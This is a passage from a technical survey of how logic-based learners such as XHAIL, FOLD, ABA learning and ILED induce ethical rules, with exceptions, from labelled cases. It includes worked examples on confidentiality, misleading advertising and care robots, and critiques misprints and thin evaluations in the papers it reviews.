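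    not authorized(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

A fourth rule, which they wrote by hand, makes it unethical to give a customer incorrect information.

This run took 9.391 seconds. With two more scenarios, the induction step alone went from 0.055 seconds to 8.809, about 160 times as long. Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that XHAIL scales poorly. It builds its starting rules from all the positive examples at once and then searches through whole sets of rules, and the number of possible sets grows very fast. It also has to start over when a new case arrives.

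### The confidentiality rule

The head of the printed confidentiality rule contains the same client twice, so the rule covers only telling a client about herself. Suppose Anna and Ben are both clients and neither is authorised to hear about the other. Ben is not authorised to hear about Anna, so the conditions hold and the rule makes it unethical to tell Anna about herself, which is harmless. The rule never forbids the harmful disclosure, telling Ben about Anna, because its head can't contain two different clients.

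This is almost certainly a misprint. A learned rule has to yield the label of every positive example, and in the confidentiality scenario the employee tells one client about a different one. XHAIL could not have accepted the printed rule for that case. Dyoub and colleagues evidently meant:

```
unethical(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))) :-
    not authorized(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
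```

Under this version, it is unethical to tell client V1 about client V2 if V1 is not authorised to know.

"Not authorized" could be default negation or, like `not_relevant`, a predicate name. A name is quite likely, because *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) uses the name `not_correct` in a hand-written rule about incorrect information. If the background knowledge connects the predicate to default negation, as it does for relevance, the two readings give the same results. Otherwise, the rule applies only if someone has recorded that the recipient lacks authorisation. The employee in the scenario never checked, so there may be no such record, and the rule would then miss the case it came from.

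Now suppose Anna asks for her own file. Even the corrected rule can make it unethical to give it to her, because V1 and V2 may be the same person. The records would have to show that Anna is authorised to hear about Anna, and hardly anyone would think to enter that. One more line of background knowledge solves the problem:

```
authorized(tell(C,infoabout(C))) :- client(C).
```

Even with this line, the rule as printed is wrong, because Ben's lack of authorisation is enough to make it unethical to tell Anna about herself.

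The corrected rule has a more serious gap. It applies only when the recipient is a client, so it does not determine whether telling a journalist, an employer or a former husband is ethical. The previous section's caller, who asks about a client's medication, is probably not a client either. People who are not clients are surely among the most likely to misuse the information.

Authorisation is also the only exception. Suppose a courier delivers Anna's heart tablets to Ben by mistake, and an employee rings to warn him what is in the box. The call gives one client information about another, so under the learned rule it is unethical unless Ben counts as authorised. A company could stretch "authorised" to cover emergencies, carers and everyone else with a good reason to know. But the exercise was meant to find out what "need-to-know" means in particular cases, and the rule only replaces that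 term with "authorised", so a person still has to decide who is authorised.

### The competitor rule

The competitor rule makes it unethical to give a customer unfavorable information about a competing company, even if the information is true. Dyoub and colleagues intended this, since they stipulated that the remark about substandard materials was true. The rule has no exceptions.

Suppose a customer mentions that she owns a rival's electric heater, and the employee knows that the rival has recalled it because it catches fire. A recall is bad information about a competitor, so under the rule it is unethical to tell her. Even a company that never wants its staff to speak ill of rivals would presumably make an exception here. If she asks outright whether the heater is safe, answering "no" breaches the competitor rule and answering "yes" breaches the rule against incorrect information, so the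 employee can only avoid both by dodging the question. The program does not rank the two rules, so it cannot indicate which breach is worse.

The rule language allows exceptions. If someone added `not safety_warning(V1)` to the rule's body, the rule would no longer apply to a remark that the program knows to be a safety warning. But XHAIL will add this condition only if the mode declarations include it and the teacher supplies a case in which an employee gave bad information about a competitor and acted ethically. Dyoub and colleagues print no such case. Whoever enters the features could also keep the rule from applying by deciding that a recall isn't "bad information". That would give the right verdict, but the exception would depend on that person's judgment and wouldn't be part of the rule.

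### A monitor for customer service chats

The next step was to run the learned rules on actual conversations. *Demo Paper* (Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis, 2020) first presented a monitor for this, and *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes it more fully under the name EthicalEvalMAS. It monitors chats between customers and a customer service agent, who may be a person or a chatbot. One small program extracts the text of the agent's answer, another translates it into ASP, a third evaluates it, and a fourth sends an alert if the answer is unethical.

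In the slogan example, a customer types "what are the features of ProductX?" and receives the answer "ProductX is environmentally friendly". The translator, which can handle only simple sentences, turns the answer into the fact `environmentally_friendly(productX)`. The monitor's knowledge base already lists this as a sensitive slogan but has no information on whether it is relevant, so the monitor treats it as irrelevant by default. The learned rule then applies, and the monitor reports that the answer is unethical and gives the reason. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program withdraws that conclusion.

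This shows non-monotonic reasoning working on a learned rule. It is a weak way to judge employees, however, because the program translates only the answer, not the customer's question. If the customer had asked "is ProductX environmentally friendly?", the same answer would have produced the same fact, and the monitor would have reported the employee for answering. To prevent this, somebody would have to enter "relevant" by hand each time.

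The customer in the example also receives the answer before the monitor evaluates it. This matters little for a slogan, since a manager can speak to the employee afterwards, but a breach of confidentiality can't be undone. Dyoub and colleagues mention that the same component could check an answer and block it before it goes out, which seems to be the only useful way to handle confidential information.

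Without the slogan rule, the monitor can derive neither "ethical" nor "unethical" for the answer. It then opens a window in which a human expert labels the case and supplies the information the learner needs. The learner at this stage is ILED, which replaces XHAIL and can revise existing rules when new cases arrive (a later section gives an example). ILED learns the rule, the program adds it to the knowledge base, and the monitor evaluates the answer again.

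Asking a person is a good response to an unfamiliar case, but it conflicts with another part of the group's work. In Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, the program includes this rule:

```
ethical(A) :- answer(A), not unethical(A).
```

This rule treats every answer as ethical unless the program can show that it is unethical. A monitor with the rule would always have a verdict, so it would never ask anyone, and at the start, with no learned rules, it would approve nearly everything. If someone extended the rule from answers to disclosures, the monitor would also approve telling the journalist about Anna. A monitor without the rule would ask too often. When the slogan turns out to be relevant, the program drops "unethical" but has no other verdict, so it would have to call the expert again. It would also call the expert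 about "Good morning, how can I help?" A company could probably compromise, for example by treating greetings and opening hours as ethical by default and sending anything about a named person to the expert.

The evidence that the monitor works is thin. Dyoub and colleagues tested it on what they call "a very small set of examples". They explain that machine ethics is a young field with little earlier material to draw on, and that privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain. They set up a website where people could contribute unethical scenarios. They also point out that one could prove logically that the system behaves according to its specification, but this doesn't help much when the specification is in doubt, because a program with the misprinted confidentiality rule would pass the same proof.

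### The robot in the care home

In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) use XHAIL again in a different setting, adapted from an example by Trevor Bench-Capon. Hal is a robot assistant in a care home, and a human named Robin teaches it. A resident called Carla tells Hal that another resident, Dave, has insulin, and asks Hal to take some for her. Taking the insulin could harm Dave if he is diabetic.

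This paper prints all its cases. There are six for the insulin question, each about a resident who has insulin at a certain time. In three of them Hal has the information that the resident is not diabetic, and taking the insulin is labelled acceptable. In the other three Hal has no such information, and the label is "unethical". XHAIL learned this rule, where P is a person and T is a time:

```
unethical(take_insulin,P,T) :-
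    person(P), time(T), not notdiabetic(P,T).
```

The awkward double negative makes taking the insulin unethical unless the program can show that the person is not diabetic. This default protects Dave when Hal has no information. One resident appears twice in the data, first labelled "unethical" and later, as a known non-diabetic, with the opposite label. Diabetes doesn't normally go away between visits, so presumably only Hal's information changed. The rule therefore concerns what Hal may do given what it knows, as the confidentiality scenario did for the employee who never checked.

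The program learns less than it seems to, because the mode declarations offer only "not diabetic" and its default negation as conditions. A single rule could therefore make it unethical to take insulin from anyone, from people Hal knows to be non-diabetic, or from people Hal does not know to be non-diabetic. Six labelled cases are easily enough to single out the last of these. But Dyoub and colleagues had already decided that only diabetes mattered. The learned rule has no condition for Dave's consent, so Hal may take insulin without permission from any resident known not to be diabetic.

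The other example is about COVID-19. Dave wants Hal to help him to the bar for a coffee, which is unethical if Dave has tested positive. XHAIL again had six labelled cases, and it learned that going out is unethical under two conditions, that the person has tested positive and that the person goes out. One resident goes out without a positive test and another has a positive test but stays in. Neither case is labelled unethical, so XHAIL could not drop either condition, although it could have dropped the slogan in the earlier example.

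This time the default is reversed, and a resident whom nobody has tested may go out. That may well be right, because taking a diabetic's insulin could kill him, while keeping every untested resident indoors would be harsh. The rule still has no exceptions, so under it, helping an infected resident out of a burning building would be unethical for Hal.

Dyoub and colleagues then describe how Hal would use the rule. A resident called Sara asks for help to get to the gym, and Hal refuses because she tested positive two days earlier. The learned rule alone doesn't give this result, because it requires her to be positive at the time she goes out, and no rule in the example carries a test result forward. In one training case, a resident is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, yet the label for time 3 is "not unethical". The paper doesn't specify how long one unit of time is, so that resident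 may have recovered. Somebody has to tell Hal how long a positive test counts, and the refusal depends on that as much as on the learned rule.

### Readable rules and few examples

Dyoub and colleagues give two main reasons for using ILP in machine ethics: people can read and correct the rules, and the learner needs only a few examples. The first reason is a good one. Anyone who reads the competitor rule can see that it has no exception for safety warnings, and anyone who tries the confidentiality rule on a client's own file can find the problem with it. These faults would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network. In their 2020 review, Dyoub and colleagues also cite an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which participants could not work out a relational concept from the data themselves, but applied it correctly once they had the definition that an ILP system had learned.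 The experiment suggests that people can use such rules, though it was not about ethics.

Someone still has to read the learned rules carefully. The confidentiality rule was published with the wrong client in its head, the part that states the conclusion. That rule is only two lines long, and a company's full set of rules would be much longer.

Readable rules also let the program explain its verdicts. In the paper on transparent agents, the interface shows the user that an answer about a slimming product is unethical because it makes a health claim without a verified certificate. Dyoub and colleagues get this explanation directly from the answer set, so it reflects the facts the program used. This is better than using a second model to estimate why the first reached its verdict. But in the care home, an honest explanation can itself be a disclosure. If Hal refuses Carla's request and tells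 her that Dave is diabetic, or even that he might be, it reveals something about Dave's health, and the learned insulin rule doesn't cover such disclosures.

The second reason, that ILP needs only a few examples, is harder to assess. Dyoub and colleagues rightly attribute it to background knowledge, which narrows down the rules the learner must consider. But people supply that knowledge, and they supply a lot of it in these examples. Somebody decided that "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan, that a remark about materials is bad information, and that diabetes matters and permission does not. Those seem to be the hard decisions. After that, XHAIL only has to find the combination of features that matches the labels, which a person could do in a few seconds from the table of five answers. The people who chose the features also knew which rule they were hoping for. The monitor also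 depends on people, because a human expert still has to supply the mode declarations for each new rule, although Dyoub and colleagues hope to automate this step.

A fair test would hold back some labelled scenarios, have someone who doesn't know the labels enter their features, and count how often the learned rules give the right verdict. Including cases like the safety recall, where a plausible rule goes wrong, would make the test more informative. The slogan run and the three-rule run don't come with such a test, and neither do the monitor and care-home examples. The running times show that XHAIL is fast enough for a handful of cases, but they don't measure how accurate its rules are.

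Some of the other claims for ILP go too far. Dyoub and colleagues argue that statistical methods only find correlations, whereas the conditions in a learned logical rule cause its conclusion. But a rule can fit the cases and still have the wrong conditions. In the slogan example, being a sensitive slogan and being irrelevant always occur together, so the learner can't tell from the cases which one makes an answer unethical. It has only a correlation to go on, as a statistical method would. Dyoub and colleagues also fault statistical methods for having to relearn the whole model when someone extends the background knowledge. But XHAIL, an ILP system, also has to relearn everything whenever a case arrives, which was one of their reasons for moving to ILED.

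They also compare their approach with earlier ILP systems, such as MedEthEx and GenEth, in which people score how far each action satisfies or violates a duty. They doubt that anyone can grade ethical duties on a scale from −2 to 2, and they consider their own approach more general because it works from plain facts about the case. That doubt is reasonable, but the earlier systems can represent one duty outweighing another, which would have helped with the competitor rule when the rival's heater caught fire.

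## How can a program discover the exceptions as well as the rule?

XHAIL, the learner in the previous section, can put "not" in front of a condition, but it has no separate step for exceptions. Other learners do. They first learn a general rule that is too broad, then collect the cases it gets wrong and look for a pattern in them. Seven made-up cases are enough to show how this works:

| Case | Features | Label |
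|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | client information | wrong |
| 4 | client information, danger, recipient cannot help | wrong |
| 5 | client information, consent, recipient cannot help | permitted |
| 6 | client information, danger | permitted |
| 7 | public information | permitted |

In cases 1 to 3, an employee passes on a client's details for no recorded reason. In case 6, a client has threatened to hurt someone and the employee tells the police. Case 4 involves a similar threat, but the employee tells a friend who can do nothing about it. In case 5, a client has agreed that a neighbour may have her new address. The neighbour could not help in an emergency, but there is no emergency in this case. In case 7, the employee gives out the shop's opening hours.

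The program has to learn the concept "wrong", so cases 1 to 4 are its positive examples and cases 5 to 7 its negative ones.

### Learning the rule first

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, present a learner called FOLD. It extends FOIL, an older ILP system by Ross Quinlan. Both begin with a rule that has no conditions, here "every disclosure is wrong", and add one condition at a time. They choose the condition with the highest *information gain*:

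gain = t × ( log₂ [p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)] − log₂ [p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)] )

The rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before the program adds the condition, and p₁ and n₁ afterwards. t is the number of positive examples the rule covers both before and after, which here equals p₁. A condition scores well if it raises the proportion of wrong cases among those the rule covers without excluding many wrong cases.

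The rule without conditions covers all seven cases, four wrong and three permitted. Adding "client information" keeps the four wrong cases and drops case 7, so its gain is 4 × (log₂ 4/6 − log₂ 4/7), or about 0.89. "Danger" and "cannot help" each keep one wrong case and one permitted case, for a gain of −0.19. "Consent" and "public information" keep no wrong cases, so their gain is zero. FOLD therefore picks "client information".

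The rule now covers cases 1 to 6, of which four are wrong and two are permitted, and FOLD searches for a second condition. Adding "danger" or "cannot help" would again leave one wrong and one permitted case, which is a worse mix. Adding "consent" would leave no wrong cases. No condition has a positive gain, yet the rule still classifies the two permitted cases, 5 and 6, as wrong.

At this stage FOLD considers only positive conditions, because negative ones can fit the examples but cover too much. In the seven cases, "no consent" and "not public" would also have had a gain of 0.89 in the first round. FOIL allows such conditions, and when Shakerin and colleagues gave it a few birds and a cat, it learned that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. That rule fits the examples but also implies that a table flies. FOLD instead learned that birds fly unless they are penguins.

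### Learning the exceptions by the same procedure

FOLD now swaps the examples. Cases 5 and 6 become positive examples of a new concept, "exception", and cases 1 to 4 become negative ones. It then starts again from a rule without conditions. "Consent" covers case 5 and none of the negative cases. Its gain is 1.58, against 0.58 for both "danger" and "cannot help", so it becomes the first exception.

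That leaves case 6. "Danger" covers it, with a gain of 1.32, but also covers case 4, and no further positive condition keeps case 6 while dropping case 4. So FOLD swaps again. Case 4 is now the positive example and case 6 the negative one, and "cannot help" separates them. The result is a default with two exceptions, one of which has an exception of its own:

```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X), not ab0(X).
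ab0(X) :- consent(X).
ab0(X) :- danger(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- cannot_help(X).
```

Cases 1 to 3 contain client information and no exception applies, so they are wrong. In case 4 the danger would excuse the disclosure, but the recipient cannot help, so the default still applies. The recipient in case 5 cannot help either, but that cancels only the exception for danger, and consent still excuses the disclosure. Case 6 falls under the exception for danger. Case 7 contains no client information, so the program cannot show that it is wrong. All seven verdicts match the labels.

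The program learned from the cases that consent was an exception and that the last feature mattered only when there was danger. But someone had to record these features, and their wording matters, as it did for "dressed" and "undressed" in the curtains rule. If an employee told a stranger on a bus about the threat, the program would classify this as wrong only if someone had entered "cannot help".

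### Checking the published algorithm

After FOLD adds a condition to a rule, it should keep only the examples that the rule still covers, but a line in the 2017 version of the pseudocode removes them. On the seven cases, this would discard cases 5 and 6, which are the exceptions, and keep case 7, which the rule doesn't cover. The line must be a misprint, because in the paper's own worked example the penguin stays in the set after the program learns "birds fly".

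*Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) corrects that line but still discards the positive examples that the rule covers. Cases 1 to 4 would then be gone when the search for exceptions begins, leaving it no counterexamples. The proportion of positive examples would always be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and every condition would have a gain of zero. Wang and Gupta's restatement of the algorithm keeps both sets and produces the four-line program above. The names may differ because Shakerin and colleagues number the innermost exception first.

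The wrong cases matter most for exceptions to exceptions. Shakerin and colleagues illustrate these with imaginary super penguins, which can fly although other penguins can't. But the printed result doesn't nest anything. It has an exception for all penguins and a separate rule that super penguins fly. That is harmless for penguins. If a program treated case 4 in the same way, it would excuse every disclosure that involves danger and then add this rule:

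```
wrong(X) :- danger(X), cannot_help(X).
```

This also fits all seven cases, but it prohibits much more. For example, it would forbid passing on a public flood warning to someone who can do nothing about the flood. In the nested version, "cannot help" only restores the ordinary ban on sharing client information, so public warnings are unaffected. The actual software can evidently nest exceptions, since its rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms contain exceptions to exceptions.

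Another weakness is that FOLD never revises a choice. Shakerin acknowledges that this kind of search can settle on a rule that looks best at one step but is not the best overall, and that too few examples can also make it less accurate. A small change to the seven cases shows the problem. Suppose the teacher had left "cannot help" out of case 5 because it seems irrelevant when nobody is in danger. After choosing "client information", FOLD would find that "cannot help" now covers case 4 and no permitted case, and would add it to the rule. The result would be a separate rule that giving client information to someone who cannot help is wrong, even with the client's consent. If the next client agreed to share her address with a neighbour and someone did enter "cannot help" for that case, the program would wrongly judge the sharing impermissible.

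Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD always stops, and that its rules cover every positive example and no negative one. However, FOLD can meet this guarantee without finding a pattern, by listing leftover examples by name. When they added a jet that flies but has no recorded features, FOLD learned the rule "X flies if X is the jet". Such a rule may reproduce a teacher's mistake, and the next section discusses how to tell mistakes from exceptions.

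### Learning exceptions as counterarguments

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) produces much the same rules in a different way. In ABA, a rule may rest on assumptions, which hold unless an argument establishes their *contrary*. For example, the rule that a disclosure is wrong if it contains client information might rest on the assumption that nothing excuses the disclosure. An argument that something does excuse it attacks that assumption. The program learns an exception by learning a rule for the assumption's contrary.

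In *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP*, De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2024) build such rules through a few transformations, which cases 1, 4 and 6 are enough to show. The program starts with the features of these three cases and their labels, "wrong" for cases 1 and 4 and "not wrong" for case 6.

*Rote learning* adds "case 1 is wrong" and "case 4 is wrong" as facts. *Folding* then replaces the name of a case with one of its features, so "X is wrong if X is case 1" becomes "X is wrong if X contains client information". But this rule makes case 6 wrong too. *Assumption introduction* adds an assumption, a(X), to the rule, and rote learning then records that the assumption's contrary, c_a, holds for case 6. The fact "case 4 is wrong" now follows from the rule, so the program deletes it.

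It then generalises the exception in the same way. Folding turns "case 6 is an exception" into "danger is an exception", which wrongly excuses case 4. The program adds a second assumption, b(X), records case 4 as an exception to the exception, and folds that into "cannot help":

```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X), a(X).
c_a(X) :- danger(X), b(X).
c_b(X) :- cannot_help(X).
```

If one reads a(X) as "not ab0(X)" and b(X) as "not ab1(X)", this is the FOLD program without its line about consent.

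Folding leaves the program a choice because case 6 contains both client information and danger. If the program had chosen "client information" for the exception, it would have reused a(X) and produced a rule that any disclosure of client information is an exception if it is not an exception. No consistent set of arguments can satisfy this rule, so the program would go back and try "danger". Unlike FOLD, it can undo a bad choice. De Angelis and colleagues consider the number of such choices the most serious problem with their method and are testing ways to reduce it.

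### When one acceptable answer is enough

A set of arguments is *stable* if no argument in it attacks another and together they attack every argument outside it. Stable sets correspond to the answer sets of a logic program. The three rules above have only one stable set for the three cases, but the earlier program for the sealed file has two, one that requires disclosure and one that forbids it.

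Under *brave* acceptance, a conclusion counts if it belongs to at least one stable set. A brave learner needs a single stable set that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *ABA Learning via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2023) used *cautious* acceptance, under which a conclusion counts only if it belongs to every stable set.

Suppose a teacher labels disclosure of the sealed file "forbidden". Under brave acceptance, the program with two answer sets fits this label because one of them forbids disclosure. It would also fit the label "not forbidden" because the other answer set does not forbid disclosure. Cautious acceptance is stricter about prohibitions and would reject the program for the label "forbidden", which must hold in every answer set. It is still lenient about permissions and would accept the program for "not forbidden", because a negative example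 only has to be missing from one answer set.

A prohibition that holds in only one of two stable sets gives little guidance, so cautious acceptance seems the better choice for a code of conduct, though it is harder to satisfy. The main example in the 2024 paper concerns which Quakers and Republicans are pacifists. The learned rules have several stable sets, some of which give the wrong answer for a person in the training data. De Angelis and colleagues point out that cautious reasoning would not work there.

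The 2023 paper has an example closer to professional judgement. A defendant is innocent by default. From four labelled people and some facts about who accused whom, the program learns that a defendant is guilty if a witness testifies against them, unless the witness is a liar. The rule would be unsuitable for a court, since any testimony from a person not known to lie is enough to convict, but it has the same structure as the rule about danger and recipients who cannot help.

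De Angelis and colleagues prove that any theory the brave learner returns fits the examples and consists of general rules, without facts about named cases. The learner also always stops if folding meets certain conditions, but it may stop without finding a theory even when one exists. A variant always finds a solution if there is one, but it may do so by listing cases by name, as FOLD does.

In the experiments, the brave learner found rules for all seven textbook puzzles and all three larger datasets. It took 23 seconds on the largest, which had 704 autism screening examples. ILASP, the comparison program, ran out of time after 15 minutes on two of the larger datasets. It found no solution for the third, a set of 40 medical cases called "acute", until the researchers added predicates for the assumptions by hand, and then took about 37 seconds. The brave learner has an advantage in learning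 exceptions because the person setting it up doesn't have to guess beforehand how many levels of exception it will need. But the comparison measures only how long the programs took to fit the examples, not how well the rules work on new ones.

A related method uses no general rules. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) builds on a technique that turns each labelled case into an argument. A new case attacks the old cases that are irrelevant to it, and the arguments that survive determine its label.

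### Earlier learners, and rules for law

FOLD and ABA learning both draw on work from the 1990s. According to Shakerin and colleagues, Dimopoulos and Kakas (1995) had a program that learned exceptions from patterns in the negative examples. It used strong negation instead of default negation and ranked its rules by priority, so an exception was a higher-priority rule with the opposite conclusion. Shakerin and colleagues credit the idea of swapping positive and negative examples to Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain.

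Inoue and Kudoh's LELP (1997) used both kinds of negation. According to Gómez and Chesñevar's *Integrating Defeasible Argumentation and Machine Learning Techniques*, LELP first finds general rules that cover the positive examples, then identifies exceptions among the negative examples and generalises them into rules that cancel the defaults. It can repeat this step to learn exceptions to exceptions. FOLD follows the same basic plan, twenty years later. Shakerin and colleagues claim that FOLD improves on LELP by handling numbers and coping better with large datasets.

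Researchers in law also took up the idea. Gómez and Chesñevar report that Governatori and Stranieri (2001) investigated whether data mining could help find defeasible rules for legal decisions, and that they argued for writing these rules in defeasible logic. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* lists in its bibliography a later paper by Johnston and Governatori (2003), which presents an algorithm for inducing defeasible theories from databases.

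A learner that uses defeasible logic has more to find. Besides the rules, it needs the ranking between them, and the version in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions. One theory that fits the seven cases is:

```
r1: client_info(X) ⇒ wrong(X)
r2: consent(X) ⇒ ¬wrong(X)
r3: danger(X) ⇒ ¬wrong(X)
r4: danger(X), cannot_help(X) ⇒ wrong(X)
r2 > r1,  r3 > r1,  r4 > r3
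```

Suppose a client has consented, there is danger, and the recipient cannot help. The theory gives no verdict because it doesn't rank r2 against r4, but under the FOLD program the consent excuses the disclosure. None of the seven training cases has this combination of features, so their labels don't show which result is right. The FOLD program's output doesn't indicate that the training cases left the question open.

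### How accurate the learned rules are

The larger tests of these learners use data that have nothing to do with ethics. Wang and Gupta's FOLD-R++ is a faster successor to FOLD that also handles numbers and allows negated conditions in the default. It stops adding conditions to a rule, and starts on the exceptions, once the remaining negative examples are few enough compared with the positive ones. They ran it on 15 public datasets, 14 from the UCI repository and one from the website Kaggle. Each time, they trained it on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the rest and averaged ten such runs. The table gives some of their results alongside those of RIPPER, an older rule learner:

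| Dataset | Examples | FOLD-R++ accuracy | FOLD-R++ rules | RIPPER accuracy | RIPPER rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | 120 | 0.99 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 2.0 |
| Heart | 270 | 0.79 | 11.7 | 0.73 | 6.2 |
| Voting | 435 | 0.95 | 10.5 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| Credit-a | 690 | 0.85 | 10.0 | 0.89 | 11.1 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 0.82 | 19.1 | 0.77 | 38.4 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 0.84 | 16.7 | 0.70 | 46.9 |
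| Rain in Australia | 145,460 | 0.78 | 40.5 | 0.65 | 175.4 |

On the small datasets, FOLD-R++ and RIPPER are about equally accurate, and RIPPER often needs fewer rules. FOLD-R++ does clearly better on the three large datasets. Its direct predecessor, FOLD-R, produced nearly 600 rules for the income data and took more than four days, while FOLD-R++ took about ten seconds. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, was slightly more accurate on the income data, at 0.86, and clearly more accurate on the rain data, at 0.83, but it doesn't output readable rules.

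Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look. The published figures for the rain data imply that about 77% of the examples have the same label, so a program that always gave that label would be roughly as accurate as FOLD-R++.

The income rules are an example of nested exceptions that a program found in real data. By default, an unmarried person earns at most $50,000 a year. Capital gains above 6,849 are an exception, but that exception doesn't apply to people aged 20 or under. This rule is easy to follow and fairly sensible. Another rule applies only to people in farming or fishing who are over 62 and no older than 63, and who meet conditions on education and capital gains. It is just as readable, but it probably reflects a handful of people in the data.

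There is some evidence that learning exceptions improves accuracy. Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R with Aleph, an ILP system that doesn't find exceptions automatically. On 125 credit applications, FOLD-R learned four rules with exceptions and was 81% accurate, against 53% for Aleph. On two datasets where FOLD-R found no exceptions, the systems were almost equally accurate.

Newer programs in the FOLD family are mostly designed to produce fewer rules. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) found that FOLD-SE was about as accurate as FOLD-R++ or better, and needed two rules for the income data where FOLD-R++ needed 13. However, FOLD-SE was about 50% slower on six of the eight datasets. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) still used FOLD-R++, partly because FOLD-SE was harder to obtain.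 Outside this family, *LearnAD* (2026) learns rules with default negation to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain networks. Like XHAIL, it relies on mode declarations.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) claims that all versions of FOLD learn from small datasets and are about as accurate as deep learning. Wang and Gupta's experiments don't establish either claim for ethical cases. They compare FOLD-R++ with RIPPER and XGBoost, neither of which is a deep learning system. Their smallest dataset has 120 examples, far more than the handful of scenarios Dyoub and colleagues used.

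Of these tests, the one closest to ethical judgement is by Shakerin and colleagues, who used 57 labour contracts, each labelled good or bad. FOLD-R learned that a contract with a wage rise above 2% is good, unless the employer offers no pension or no help with long-term disability. It was 94% accurate, compared with 89% for Aleph. The contracts came with 16 features already recorded, such as wages, holidays and pensions.

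## What should the program do when cases disagree or arrive later?

FOLD and the ABA learners in the previous section need all their cases at the start and search for rules that fit every label. But a company's cases arrive over years, and the people who label them will sometimes disagree or make mistakes. ILED, which Dyoub and colleagues adopted in place of XHAIL, can handle cases that arrive later but not conflicting labels.

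### Revising a rule without starting over

*Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2014) presents ILED, a method for learning rules from a stream of data, such as surveillance video in which people meet, walk together or fight. Cases arrive in batches called windows. If the current rules label every case in a new window correctly, ILED keeps them. If a rule covers a case it shouldn't, ILED narrows the rule by adding a condition. If the rules miss a positive case, ILED adds a new rule.

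Narrowing a rule by adding conditions could stop it from covering older cases that it should cover. To prevent this, ILED keeps a *support set* of candidate rules for each rule. Like the rules XHAIL builds in its deduction step, each candidate contains every permitted condition that was true of some case the rule covers. ILED takes new conditions only from these candidates, so the narrowed rule still covers the old cases and ILED doesn't need to recheck them. A new rule might cover old cases that it shouldn't, so ILED checks it once against every earlier window.

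This saves a lot of time. On real video data, XHAIL needed 26 minutes to learn from 900 training examples, while ILED processed them in windows of 50 and took 23 seconds in total. Their rules had almost the same precision (the share of reported events that were real), at 99.97% for XHAIL and 99.77% for ILED. On harder artificial data, XHAIL took nearly six hours and ILED took 34 seconds, but ILED's precision was lower, at 58% compared with 64% for XHAIL.

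ILED never deletes a rule or a condition, because undoing an earlier step could require searching the whole history again. Keeping every rule and condition becomes a problem when cases disagree.

### The misleading advertising example

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub and colleagues use ILED to teach a chatbot about misleading advertising. They want it to learn that calling a product a healthy way to lose weight without significant evidence is unethical, and that it should not manipulate customers' emotions or spread the false belief that only this product can save them. The paper lists six steps, each with one answer to a customer. The first answer is the weight-loss claim, the third is "without our product you become fat", and the other four have placeholder names.

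| Step | Recorded about the answer | Label | Printed rules: an answer is unethical if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no supporting evidence | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | supporting evidence | not unethical | it has no supporting evidence |
| 3 | exploits emotions, spreads false belief | unethical | (unchanged) |
| 4 | exploits emotions, doesn't spread false belief | not unethical | it has no supporting evidence, or it spreads false belief |
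| 5 | does neither | not unethical | (unchanged) |
| 6 | exploits emotions, spreads false belief | unethical | it has no supporting evidence, or it does both |

The learned rules may use the conditions that the answer has no supporting evidence, that it exploits emotions, and that it spreads a false belief. The first is a predicate called `not_SupportEvidence`, which could be a fact that somebody has to enter or could hold whenever the records contain no evidence. *An Approach Towards Ethical Chatbots in Customer Service*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, also uses ILED and defines similar predicates by default negation. This suggests the second reading, but the printed steps don't work under either one.

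Steps 1 and 2 work either way. After one unethical answer, the shortest rule that fits is that every answer is unethical. The second answer contradicts this rule, so ILED adds the missing condition from the support set.

Step 3 is wrong if somebody has to enter the lack of evidence as a fact. Nobody entered it for the third answer, so the rule doesn't cover that answer, although its label is "unethical". ILED should add a rule here, but the printed rules stay the same. The new rule appears in step 4 instead, where none is needed because the fourth answer is not unethical and the old rule doesn't cover it. Step 5 is fine. In step 6, the printed rule about false belief gains a condition, although the rule already covers the answer and gives the right label. An extra condition can only make a rule cover fewer answers, so ILED has no reason to add one here.

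If the program assumes there is no supporting evidence unless the records contain some, step 3 works, because they contain none for that answer. (The candidate rule printed for it should then include "no supporting evidence", but it doesn't.) Step 4 fails, because the records contain no evidence for the fourth answer either. The first rule therefore makes it unethical, contrary to its label. ILED can't repair this, because the only one of the three conditions that is true of the first answer, "no supporting evidence", is also true of the fourth. Step 5 is worse, because the first and fifth answers now have the same features and opposite labels.

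The simplest correction is to treat the lack of evidence as an entered fact and leave the six cases alone:

```
% after step 1
unethical(X) :- answer(X).

% after step 2
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X).

% after step 3; steps 4 to 6 change nothing
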